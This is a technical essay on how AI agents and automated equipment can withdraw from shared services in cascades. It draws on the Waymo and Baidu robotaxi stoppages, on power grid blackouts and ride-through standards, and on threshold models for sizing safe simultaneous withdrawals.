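An open circuit breaker saves the agent from waiting on a service that is unlikely to answer, and it gives an overloaded service time to recover. The main danger comes when the waiting time ends. Breakers that opened together and have the same waiting time will send their trial requests together. Because the trials are a light load, a service that is still weak may answer them all. The breakers then close, and the service receives the full load a moment later.

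As on the grid, the effect of a pause also depends on whether it removes demand or supply. An agent that stops buying computing time leaves more for others, but one that stops offering to buy and sell shares may make it harder for others to trade just when prices are moving fastest.

An agent can also withdraw more selectively by cutting off only the peer it suspects. Reid and colleagues describe a company in which a personnel agent processes new employees, an IT agent gives them access to computers and a finance agent sets up their pay. If the finance agent receives strange messages from the personnel agent, it can stop accepting them. This prevents payments to fake employees if an attacker has taken over the personnel agent, but it leaves real employees unpaid if the messages were harmless.

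If many agents use the same test for suspicious behavior, one unusual but harmless message could lead all of them to cut off a healthy peer at once. Requiring agents to stay connected to every peer would be worse, however, because an infected agent does more damage the longer others accept its messages.

An agent that falls back to a default answer keeps operating, but with less information. For example, a shopping agent that cannot get a current price might use the last one it saw. This puts no further load on the failed service, but many agents may act on the same outdated price. The infrastructure operator may also overlook the fault because orders keep arriving as usual.

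Some defaults work well because everyone uses the same one. When a traffic signal loses power, drivers in California treat the intersection as a four-way stop and take turns. Robotaxis can follow that rule too, and those in San Francisco mostly did.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation contributed to a blackout across nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic signals went dark, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay home. Waymo, a robotaxi company and sister company of Google, provides tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

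Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, though, a car first asks a remote human helper to confirm that it can safely go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment. The check had worked in smaller outages.

It also caused no notable trouble during the first hours of this outage. Some signals were out by noon. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number, and helpers took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. It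 resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

A small excess of requests can produce long waits. Waymo has not disclosed how many helpers it had, but suppose there were ten and each could answer two requests a minute, for a total of 20. If 25 requests arrived each minute, the backlog would grow by five a minute. After eight minutes, 40 cars would be waiting and a new request would take two minutes to reach a helper. After 20 minutes, there would be 100 cars waiting and a five-minute delay, even with every helper working at full speed.

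### What the 120-second measure counts

The commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of nearly two for each of the 829 cars. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on its own, though it may first have needed an answer from a helper. Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the remaining cars manually, including some that had parked out of the way of traffic.

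Waymo cautioned that not all of these stops were related to dark signals. Other drivers were behaving erratically, the blackout had made traffic heavier, and some cars were waiting behind a stationary vehicle. It added that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. The total is therefore an upper limit on the number of long stops caused by confirmation requests, and the true number could be much lower.

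The measure can also understate the disruption. It omits waits of less than two minutes and counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. It ignores location, so a car at the curb counts as much as one in front of a fire engine.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at those signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. Most cars handled most intersections as designed, but the remaining cases were enough to cause a backlog.

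The backlog may also have made itself worse. Waymo says congestion was both a result of its waiting cars and a possible reason for some of the stops, so a car waiting for a helper could have delayed other Waymo cars behind it. The published figures do not show how often this happened.

### Blocked responders and Waymo's repairs

City supervisors held a hearing on the blackout on March 2, 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported afterward that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the original substation fire. People had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, which agrees with the company's figure of just under 4 percent of 1,593 stops. (SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to count stops as cars.)

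The same surge of requests slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials complained that the company once took almost an hour to respond. First responders moved at least two cars themselves. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, who said responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Waymo apologized, but it declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it had for each remote helper. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how large a surge the company could handle today.

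Waymo has made two changes that directly address the surge. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that cars at dark signals in such a region would not need to contact a helper (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

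The regional mark is the stronger of these fixes because it removes most of the requests instead of helping staff notice them. But it makes the whole fleet depend on one piece of information. If Waymo marks a region late, the surge in requests can begin before the mark takes effect. If it marks the wrong region, every car there will be less cautious than it should be.

### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Some had stopped in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, with fast traffic passing on both sides.

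AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* attributes the figure of more than 100 cars to a preliminary police investigation. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Li and Woo, 2026) attributes a similar figure, at least 100, to a traffic officer in a news video. The police reported no injuries and said that passengers had left the cars safely. They blamed a system failure but did not explain what had failed, and said that the investigation was continuing.

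Baidu said even less. A screen in one car displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive in five minutes. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that in another car, an automated voice message gave a "network issue" as the cause about half an hour after the stop. Those messages are the closest Baidu has come to an explanation. In September, 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not published the cause or the details of its repairs.

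Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a failure of the driving software. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that this triggered a "minimal risk" response, in which they stopped where they were. An industry insider quoted by 金融科技日报 also thought an automatic safety check had probably stopped the cars.

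One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was in a car that stopped on an elevated road and moved off the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. If Lu's description is accurate, the car could still drive, which fits a lost connection better than a breakdown of the car itself. But this is one case among more than 100, and neither Baidu nor the police have confirmed the explanation.

The stop protected passengers from a car that might have been driving without supervision, but exposed them to other traffic. Videos showed other vehicles had hit some of the stationary cars from behind. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over to the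 roadside.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day and returned to parts of the city in August. In the meantime, China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). In July, San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that authorizations were back in force.

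### Too few helpers or a fleet-wide fault

Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) treats both events as evidence that relying on central cloud systems makes robotaxis vulnerable. That fits Wuhan if the cars lost communication, as reported. Waymo says its cars in San Francisco could still reach the company, but there were too few people to answer them.

The San Francisco fleet also failed gradually. The blackout gave many cars the same reason to ask for help, but each request did little harm until the helpers fell behind. After that, each new request made the others wait longer. This resembles a cascade, although it began with a common cause. As far as anyone has reported, the cars in Wuhan stopped because of a shared fault, not because other cars had stopped. That makes it a common-cause withdrawal, like that of the inverters that tripped on a false frequency reading.

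Human help ran short in both cities. Waymo's cars stood still because helpers were slow to answer, whereas Baidu's cars had already stopped when their passengers began calling for help. Faster answers would have shortened the Baidu passengers' wait but not prevented the stoppage.

The numbers of vehicles are also hard to compare. San Francisco's 1,593 is the number of stops, and most of those ended with the car driving away. In Wuhan, police described more than 100 cars as unable to move. The 63 manual retrievals in San Francisco are a closer match, but they include cars that were not blocking traffic.

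Neither company's fix would have solved the other's problem. Marking a blackout region would not have helped cars on Wuhan's ring roads, which have no traffic lights, and more remote helpers could not have reached Baidu's cars if the connection was down. A car that loses its connection needs to be able to leave the traffic lane on its own. A draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would forbid cars to depend on remote assistance for driving (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). In San Francisco, cars that could pull over on their own might have cleared some intersections, but any car that still needed a human's permission to continue would have waited at the curb in the same queue for it.

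## Working out how many agents may withdraw at once

Grid operators hold reserve power for the largest sudden loss they plan for. NERC's *BAL-002-3*, the North American standard for these reserves, requires each responsible operator to determine its "Most Severe Single Contingency" and keep at least that much in reserve. Operators in continental Europe share one figure, which ARERA (2025), Italy's energy regulator, gives as 3,000 MW for either a sudden shortage or a sudden surplus. The figure is based on the worst combination of outages that the operators expect.

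This method works well if plants fail independently. Suppose that each of 100 solar plants produces 30 MW and has a 1 percent chance of tripping during a fault. If they trip independently, the chance that six or more trip together is about 1 in 1,900, so a reserve of 150 MW would nearly always be enough. If all 100 share the setting that causes the trip, there is a 1 percent chance of losing all 3,000 MW. The average loss is 30 MW in both cases, but losing all the plants at once could use up Europe's whole reserve. The Blue Cut inverters that shared a 57-hertz setting were such a group.

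The EU rule on reserves allows planning for such a group. The British version, *Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*, defines the planned loss as the largest imbalance that an instantaneous change in power may cause, and gives a single generating unit only as an example. The North American standard is narrower. NERC's *BAL-002-2 Background Document* (2015) explains that the standard does not address losses above the most severe single contingency, but notes that these multi-unit events, "although unlikely, do occur". In 2017 FERC told NERC to study the risks of such losses.

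European transmission operators have also proposed sizing reserves by probability. Under the *Methodology for performing the probabilistic dimensioning of FCR in CE synchronous area*, from their association, ENTSO-E, reserves should fall short no more than once in 20 years. Such a calculation underestimates the risk if it treats plants that share a setting as independent.

### Counting agents that react alike

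The loss to plan for is the largest group of AI agents that would react the same way to one trigger, and that group can include agents from many companies. Suppose 1,000 agents from 40 companies use the same cloud service. The largest company runs 90 of them, but 400 agents at 25 companies use the same client library, which by default gives up after three attempts. A burst of errors that outlasts three attempts could remove all 400, more than four times as many as a failure at the largest company.

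An infrastructure operator can find the largest group of agents that would withdraw at once by grouping agents by trigger instead of by owner. For each plausible trigger, such as a three-second burst of errors or a lost connection, the operator adds up the agents that would withdraw within the same few seconds. An agent can belong to several groups, because it may share a library with some agents and a model with others. The total should also reflect each agent's workload, since ten agents that each send 1,000 requests a second matter more than 500 that each send one.

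### How alike different models are

Recent measurements give little support for assuming that agents running on different companies' models will react differently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference.

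The extra models add little accuracy because their errors are highly correlated. By a standard formula, the average of n forecasters whose errors have equal size and correlation r is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

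*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Agreement is more likely on multiple-choice tests because they offer only a few wrong answers, but the vote's poor result shows that the shared errors mattered.

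Models may also be growing more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Its main measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the right answers that accurate models share do not raise their measured similarity.

These experiments measured answers to questions, not decisions to leave a failing service. The server experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari is closer to that decision. With four of the five models, nearly every agent went to the same server. Until a test shows that agents on different models react differently, an operator should count them as one group. Using different models would not help if withdrawal is triggered by a retry limit in a library that all the agents share.

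### When withdrawals cause more withdrawals

A group that reacts alike determines the size of the first loss. Whether others follow depends on how much the loss worsens conditions for them and how much they can tolerate. A short formula combines the two. Let stress be a measure of how bad conditions are, such as the share of requests that fail, and let each agent have a threshold, the level of stress above which it leaves. The formula uses four quantities:

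- s0 is the stress that the disturbance causes before anyone leaves.
- x is the share of agents that have withdrawn.
- b is the stress that would be added if every agent withdrew, so a share x adds b·x.
- F(s) is the share of agents whose threshold lies below stress s.

Withdrawals stop when the share that has left equals the share whose threshold lies below the resulting stress:

x = F(s0 + b·x)

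If the equation has several solutions, a population that starts fully connected ends at the smallest one.

Suppose thresholds are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.50 and the disturbance causes a stress of 0.15. With no feedback (b = 0), the 12.5 percent of agents with thresholds below 0.15 leave, and nobody follows. At b = 0.2, their departure raises stress to 0.175, which drives out another 6.25 percent. Each further round is half as large as the one before, and the total is 25 percent. At b = 0.36, each round is 90 percent as large as the last. The rounds would add up to 125 percent, so everyone leaves.

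The ratio of each round of withdrawals to the previous one is b times the density of thresholds (the share of agents per unit of stress). Here the density is 1/0.40, or 2.5, so the ratio is 0.5 at b = 0.2 and 0.9 at b = 0.36. Above b = 0.40, the ratio exceeds 1 and each round is larger than the last, even if the first is tiny.

Even below 1, a cascade can empty the system if the first round is large enough, as it was at b = 0.36. With the same b but an initial stress of 0.101, only 0.25 percent of agents would have left in the first round, and only 2.5 percent would have left in total. At b = 0.45, a first round of 0.25 percent would eventually have caused every agent to leave.

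Identical thresholds produce all-or-nothing results. If every agent has a threshold of 0.30, nobody leaves at a stress of 0.29 and everybody leaves at 0.31, whatever the value of b. Feedback still matters if a false reading or a bad update removes some agents first. The others stay as long as the added stress does not take them past their thresholds, so the largest share that can withdraw at once without driving out anyone else is:

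(t − s0)/b

Here t is the lowest threshold among the remaining agents. With t = 0.30, s0 = 0.15 and b = 0.5, the limit on simultaneous withdrawals is 30 percent. In the earlier example, 40 percent of the agents used one library, so its retry limit could start a cascade among the rest.

This model draws on Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. Each person joins a riot once the number of others rioting reaches their threshold. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person riots. The average threshold is almost the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether a cascade will happen.

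In Duncan Watts's model from *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), each member of a network responds only to its neighbors. A change that starts small can spread widely if enough of the members that would change in response to a single neighbor are connected to one another. This model suits agents that depend on a few particular peers, while the formula above suits agents that share one service.

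Finding the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. Operators rarely know agents' thresholds, and they may be able to estimate b only from past incidents or tests.

### Failover among several services

For failover, stress is the load on each service as a share of its capacity. Suppose five identical services each run at 70 percent, so together they carry 3.5 times what one can handle. If one fails and its load spreads evenly, each of the other four runs at 87.5 percent. If two fail, the remaining three would have to run at 117 percent, so they fail too. In general, n services can survive the loss of k if each normally runs at no more than 1 − k/n of its capacity. To survive two losses, the five services would have to stay at or below 60 percent.

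The first loss adds 17.5 percentage points to the load on each remaining service, and the second adds about 29. The feedback therefore grows as services fail, so an estimate of b from a small incident will be too low for a large one.

Assuming an even spread is also optimistic. If every agent on the failed service has the same first substitute, the substitute's load rises to 140 percent and it fails too. The other three cannot carry the total load, so all five services fail, even though the four that remained after the first failure had room for its load. Retries add more requests and reduce the safe load further.

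### Why agents leave too early

An agent's owner also has a reason to choose a threshold that is too low for the group. Suppose an agent loses 100 if it stays through a disturbance that turns out to be serious, and nothing if the disturbance passes. Leaving always costs it 5, and its departure costs other agents 20. If there is a 10 percent chance that the disturbance is serious, the average costs are:

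| Choice | Cost to the agent | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The agent saves 5 by leaving, but the group loses 15. More generally, leaving benefits the agent whenever the chance of a serious disturbance is above 5 percent, but it benefits the group only when the chance is above 25 percent. A rational agent will therefore leave too early when the chance is between those two figures. If it expects others to leave, it will also expect conditions to get worse, which gives it a reason to leave sooner.

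The less an agent loses by leaving, the lower the risk at which it will leave, which helps explain why data centers switch to their batteries so readily. A penalty of 20 for leaving would raise this cutoff from 5 to 25 percent, in line with the group's.

Sometimes an agent helps the others by leaving, as when a client stops sending requests to an overloaded service. If leaving saved the others 3 in this example, the group's cutoff would be 2 percent, so an agent that waited for 5 percent would stay too long.

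### Germany's 50.2-hertz rule

In Germany, a technical rule created a common threshold. The European grid normally runs at 50 hertz. Michael Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, writes that requirements from 2005 and 2006 obliged generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if frequency reached 50.2 hertz. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the body that sets technical rules for German grids, confirms that they "had to disconnect". German installers who used 50.2 hertz were following their standard correctly, unlike the North American manufacturers that chose 57 hertz after misreading theirs.

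When the rule began, Germany had little solar power. By 2012 it had about 31 gigawatts (GW), roughly 70 percent of it on the low-voltage network. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that about 9 GW could have shut down at once. Döring puts the worst case at about 14 GW. Both figures are far above the 3 GW that Europe's reserves could cover. Frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz during major European disturbances in 2003 and 2006, when there was much less solar power to lose.

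High frequency means that the grid has too much generation, so some plants should disconnect. In the formula, b is negative because each disconnection relieves the stress. The danger is that too many plants will disconnect before any of them can detect the improvement. If the surplus is 2 GW and 9 GW of generation disconnects, the grid is left 7 GW short.

The government ordered a retrofit by ordinance in July 2012. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung zum Erlass der Systemstabilitätsverordnung und zur Änderung der Anreizregulierungsverordnung* (2012) gave priority to inverters that reduce their output gradually as frequency rises. If a low-voltage inverter would have to be replaced to do this, it had to be set to shut down at one of eight frequencies from 50.30 to 51.00 hertz instead, or at one of eight from 50.25 to 50.95 hertz if it allowed finer adjustment. Installers could not choose the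 setting. Transmission operators had to supply it for each inverter, and the ordinance required the settings to be spread evenly across the affected capacity in each control area. Inverters that could not use these settings without being replaced were exempt.

If all 9 GW had used the first eight settings, each step of 0.1 hertz would have disconnected about 1.1 GW. Disconnections could then have stopped once the surplus was gone.

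Fixing the common setting took years. FNN expected installers to visit most sites in person, at a rate of 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, and estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million. It counted about 315,000 systems, and Döring later put the number at about 400,000. Rooftop systems of up to 10 kilowatts were exempt. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that the work was delayed because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. Developers can update many software agents remotely, but an infrastructure operator would still have to find out who runs them.

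Germany had a similar problem at low frequency, where wind, biomass and other plants with a combined capacity of 27 GW would have shut down at 49.5 hertz. Here b is positive, because losing generation deepens the shortage. The amended ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), bars these plants from disconnecting automatically between 47.5 and 50.2 hertz. It spreads their upper disconnection settings evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 hertz, so that they disconnect in turn when frequency is high and losing generation helps.

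### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a cascade that took less than 90 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that several weaknesses combined to let voltage rise quickly, with no single root cause. Generators disconnected to avoid damage from the high voltage, in the first blackout of this kind in Europe.

Each disconnection raised the voltage further. Spanish solar and wind plants lowered voltage by absorbing reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. They absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that tripped stopped absorbing it. The lines that had carried its electricity also became more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, calls this a "vicious circle", and it corresponds to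 a positive b in the formula.

The grid was already close to the point where plants would leave. In the half hour before the blackout, operators had damped two bouts of oscillation by reconnecting lines and cutting exports, among other steps. These worked, but they also raised voltage. The losses then came quickly:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units tripped or cut output |
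| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected |

Net demand on local networks also rose by about 317 MW in the first minute, partly because rooftop solar systems that grid operators could not monitor had tripped.

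By 12:33:18 the grid had lost more than 2.5 GW of generation, less than the 3 GW loss that Europe keeps reserves to cover. Those reserves protect frequency across the continent, but the immediate problem in Spain was local voltage. An operator of agents would likewise need a separate limit for each kind of harm that withdrawals can cause. A cloud region might have enough computing capacity for a failover but too little network capacity to carry the traffic.

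Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, generators had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they had entered service. The panel found that some were set to trip at lower voltages and that others tripped without a delay to let a spike pass. Bialek points out that voltage on the Spanish transmission grid stayed below 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, after the earlier losses had occurred. But the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 928 MW group tripped, so nobody knows how much of the loss came from wrong settings.

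Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, the same level at which some plants could disconnect. Even with full compliance, t − s0 in the formula for the safe share could therefore have fallen to zero, which means that no plant could have withdrawn safely.

Shared equipment made some plants disconnect together. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored, notes that many renewable plants connect through collector substations owned by third parties. When protection at a substation tripped on high voltage, it disconnected the plants behind it regardless of their own settings, so for planning purposes each such substation was a single unit.

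No generators tripped in Portugal before 12:33:18, although one of the large early losses was near Badajoz, on the Portuguese border. Portugal's upper voltage limit was 420 kilovolts, and its larger renewable plants helped to control voltage. Bialek credits these arrangements with keeping Portugal free of voltage problems until the Spanish grid brought down the Portuguese one. The panel's simulations also indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The extra capacity would have reduced the effect of each plant's disconnection without changing the threshold at which any plant disconnected.

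Automatic equipment disconnected customers as frequency fell, as designed. Disconnecting customers helps when generation is short, but here it also removed devices that were absorbing reactive power, which made the high voltage worse. Bialek adds that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout.

### Staggered or uniform thresholds

Germany staggered its upper settings, but the formula shows that staggering does not always help. The table compares thresholds spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.50 with a uniform threshold of 0.30, their average. It uses b = 0.2 where departures add stress and b = −0.2 where they relieve it. With a uniform threshold, all the agents leave before the first departures can have any effect, so b makes no difference.

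| Initial stress | Staggered, departures add stress | Staggered, departures relieve stress | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 25% leave | 8% leave | Nobody leaves |
| 0.25 | 75% leave | 25% leave | Nobody leaves |
| 0.31 | Everyone leaves | 35% leave | Everyone leaves |

When withdrawals relieve stress, staggering them keeps all the agents from leaving at once, though it causes some small losses in milder disturbances. This is usually worthwhile because operators hold reserves for small losses. Staggering around the same average can be worse when withdrawals add stress, because the most sensitive agents leave first and push out others that would have stayed. Spain's plants disconnected even though their settings varied.

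With weaker feedback, staggering the thresholds can still limit a severe disturbance. At b = 0.05 and an initial stress of 0.31, 60 percent of the agents leave instead of all of them. But if agents can safely tolerate more stress, raising every threshold works better. With every threshold at 0.50, no agents leave in any of these cases. NERC gave solar plant owners similar advice after the Canyon 2 fire. Because equipment differs in what it can withstand, following that advice would also make the thresholds vary somewhat.

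Fixed staggering is also unfair. A German solar plant set to disconnect at 50.3 hertz will lose output more often than one set to 51 hertz, although neither owner has done anything wrong. Software agents could avoid this by drawing a new threshold at random for each disturbance, but the threshold would need a minimum so that no agent could leave during a disturbance that all should ride through.

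## Defining the disturbance and the region where an agent must stay

To set a minimum below which no agent may leave, rule-makers have to choose what to measure, where to measure it and over what period. They can then mark the must-stay region on a plot of severity against duration.

NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* (PRC-029-1) defines one such region for voltage (Requirement R1) and another for frequency (Requirement R3). Both requirements apply to the "design and operation" of each plant. An owner can therefore violate them by using settings that would make a plant trip too early, even if no fault has yet caused a trip. An owner also violates them if a plant with correct settings trips too early.

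The standard took effect in the United States on October 1, 2026. Large plants already running before April 2025 had to meet the design part by that date, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional organizations. The operation part applies to them only as their recording equipment becomes available.

### Voltage and duration

Requirement R1 sets these minimum times:

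| Voltage (per unit) | Wind plants | Solar plants, batteries and others | What the plant must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None | None | May trip |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second | 1 second | Stay and exchange current |
| Above 1.05, up to 1.10 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Operate normally |
| 0.90 to 1.05 | No limit | No limit | Operate normally |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | Stay and exchange current |
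| 0.50 to 0.70 | 2.5 seconds | 3 seconds | Stay and exchange current |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds | Stay and exchange current |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.16 seconds | 0.32 seconds | Stay and exchange current |
| Below 0.10 | 0.16 seconds | 0.32 seconds | May pause, but may not trip |

The must-stay region covers everything except the first row, up to the times shown. The last row is the permissive region.

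If a fault pulls a solar plant's voltage down to 0.40 per unit, the plant must stay connected for at least 1.2 seconds and may trip only if the voltage stays that low for longer, unless one of R1's four exceptions applies. The shortest minimum time, 0.16 seconds, is almost four times as long as the 2016 Blue Cut fault, which lasted 42 milliseconds.

Most inverters in service at the time of that fire paused whenever voltage fell below 0.9 per unit. During a voltage dip, the new rule allows them to pause only when voltage is below 0.10 per unit. It also forbids an inverter from tripping just because its phase-locked loop has lost track of the grid's wave. Such trips were the largest cause of the 2021 loss in Odessa, Texas.

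NERC took the idea of these zones from IEEE 2800-2022, a voluntary standard for large inverter-based plants. After a draft failed its third ballot, NERC held a conference in September 2024. According to FERC, NERC considered stricter criteria but rejected them because of industry comments at that conference. The boundaries therefore reflect what the industry would accept as well as the grid's needs.

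### Where to measure, and for how long

Voltage varies within a plant, so the rule has to specify a single place to measure it. PRC-029-1 uses the high-voltage side of the main transformer, which connects the plant to the transmission grid and raises the plant's voltage to the grid's level.

Individual inverters have no access to that value because they have no information about voltage on the far side of the transformer, as EPRI engineers point out in ESIG's *Forum for the Implementation of Reliability Standards for Transmission (i2X FIRST)* (2026), a set of slides from an association of grid engineers. The plant's owner therefore has to work out, for example by simulation, what the inverters will measure at their own terminals when the grid reaches each boundary in the table.

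A reading also has to cover enough time to exclude momentary spikes. The standard uses root-mean-square voltage, a type of average over the alternating current cycle. It forbids instantaneous trip settings that rely on voltage filtered over less than one cycle (about 16.6 milliseconds). Such settings caused most of the trips during the Canyon 2 fire.

### Frequency and its rate of change

Under Requirement R3, a plant must keep running indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz. From 57.0 to 58.8 hertz, and from 61.2 to 61.8 hertz, it must keep running for a total of 299 seconds in any ten minutes. Outside those ranges, it may trip.

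The earlier standard, PRC-024-2, required a plant in the western grid to stay connected for only 0.75 seconds at 57.3 hertz, so the new minimum is about 400 times as long. NERC also replaced the entry "Instantaneous Trip", which had misled manufacturers, with "May trip".

Frequency is typically measured over three to six cycles, and owners are not allowed to base settings on a single point. At Blue Cut, a jump in the voltage wave made one cycle look like 57 hertz. Such a jump averages out to 58.9 hertz over three cycles and 59.5 over six, and a plant has to run indefinitely at either frequency.

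R3 applies only while frequency is changing by no more than 5 hertz per second in either direction. Owners average this rate over at least 0.1 seconds, in which the limit allows a change of 0.5 hertz, and exclude the period when a fault occurs and clears. Without these conditions, a false reading of a drop from 60 to 57 hertz in one cycle would count as 180 hertz per second and exempt the plant from the requirement to stay.

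The voltage table applies only while frequency is inside its own must-stay region. If a rule for agents used several quantities, it would likewise have to specify how they combine.

### Repeated disturbances

Several dips in quick succession can strain equipment more than one. Under PRC-029-1, the time a plant spends in each voltage range is therefore totaled over any ten-second period, including time from separate dips. The plant is also allowed to trip if voltage leaves the range for normal operation more than four times in ten seconds.

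A plant can reach either the limit on the number of dips or the limit on their total duration first. At 0.40 per unit, a plant has to tolerate 1.2 seconds in total. Four dips of 0.1 seconds add up to only 0.4 seconds, so the plant may trip at the fifth dip because it exceeds the limit on number. If each dip lasts 0.5 seconds, the plant may trip during the third, when the total passes 1.2 seconds. Below 0.25 per unit, a wind plant has to tolerate only 0.16 seconds in total, so it may trip during a second dip of 0.1 seconds.

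### The South Australian blackout of 2016

On September 28, 2016, wind farms in South Australia kept running through a series of voltage dips, then shut down because there had been too many. The whole state lost power. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), a report by the grid operator, AEMO, attributes the dips to tornadoes that damaged three transmission lines.

| Time | Voltage at Davenport substation (per unit) | Lasting effect on wind farms |
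|---|---|---|
| 16:16:46 | 0.85 | None |
| 16:17:33 | 0.60 | None |
| 16:17:59 | 0.40 | None |
| 16:18:08 | 0.40 | Five farms exceed a limit of two dips |
| 16:18:13 | 0.40 | None from the limits |
| 16:18:14 | 0.40 | Three farms exceed a limit of five dips |

The wind turbines counted how often they had ridden through a dip in the past two minutes. Five farms had a limit of two ride-throughs and lost most of their output, about 198 MW, at the third dip deep enough to count. Three farms with a limit of five lost another 194 MW after the sixth dip. The Waterloo wind farm also rode through six dips but kept running because its limit was ten.

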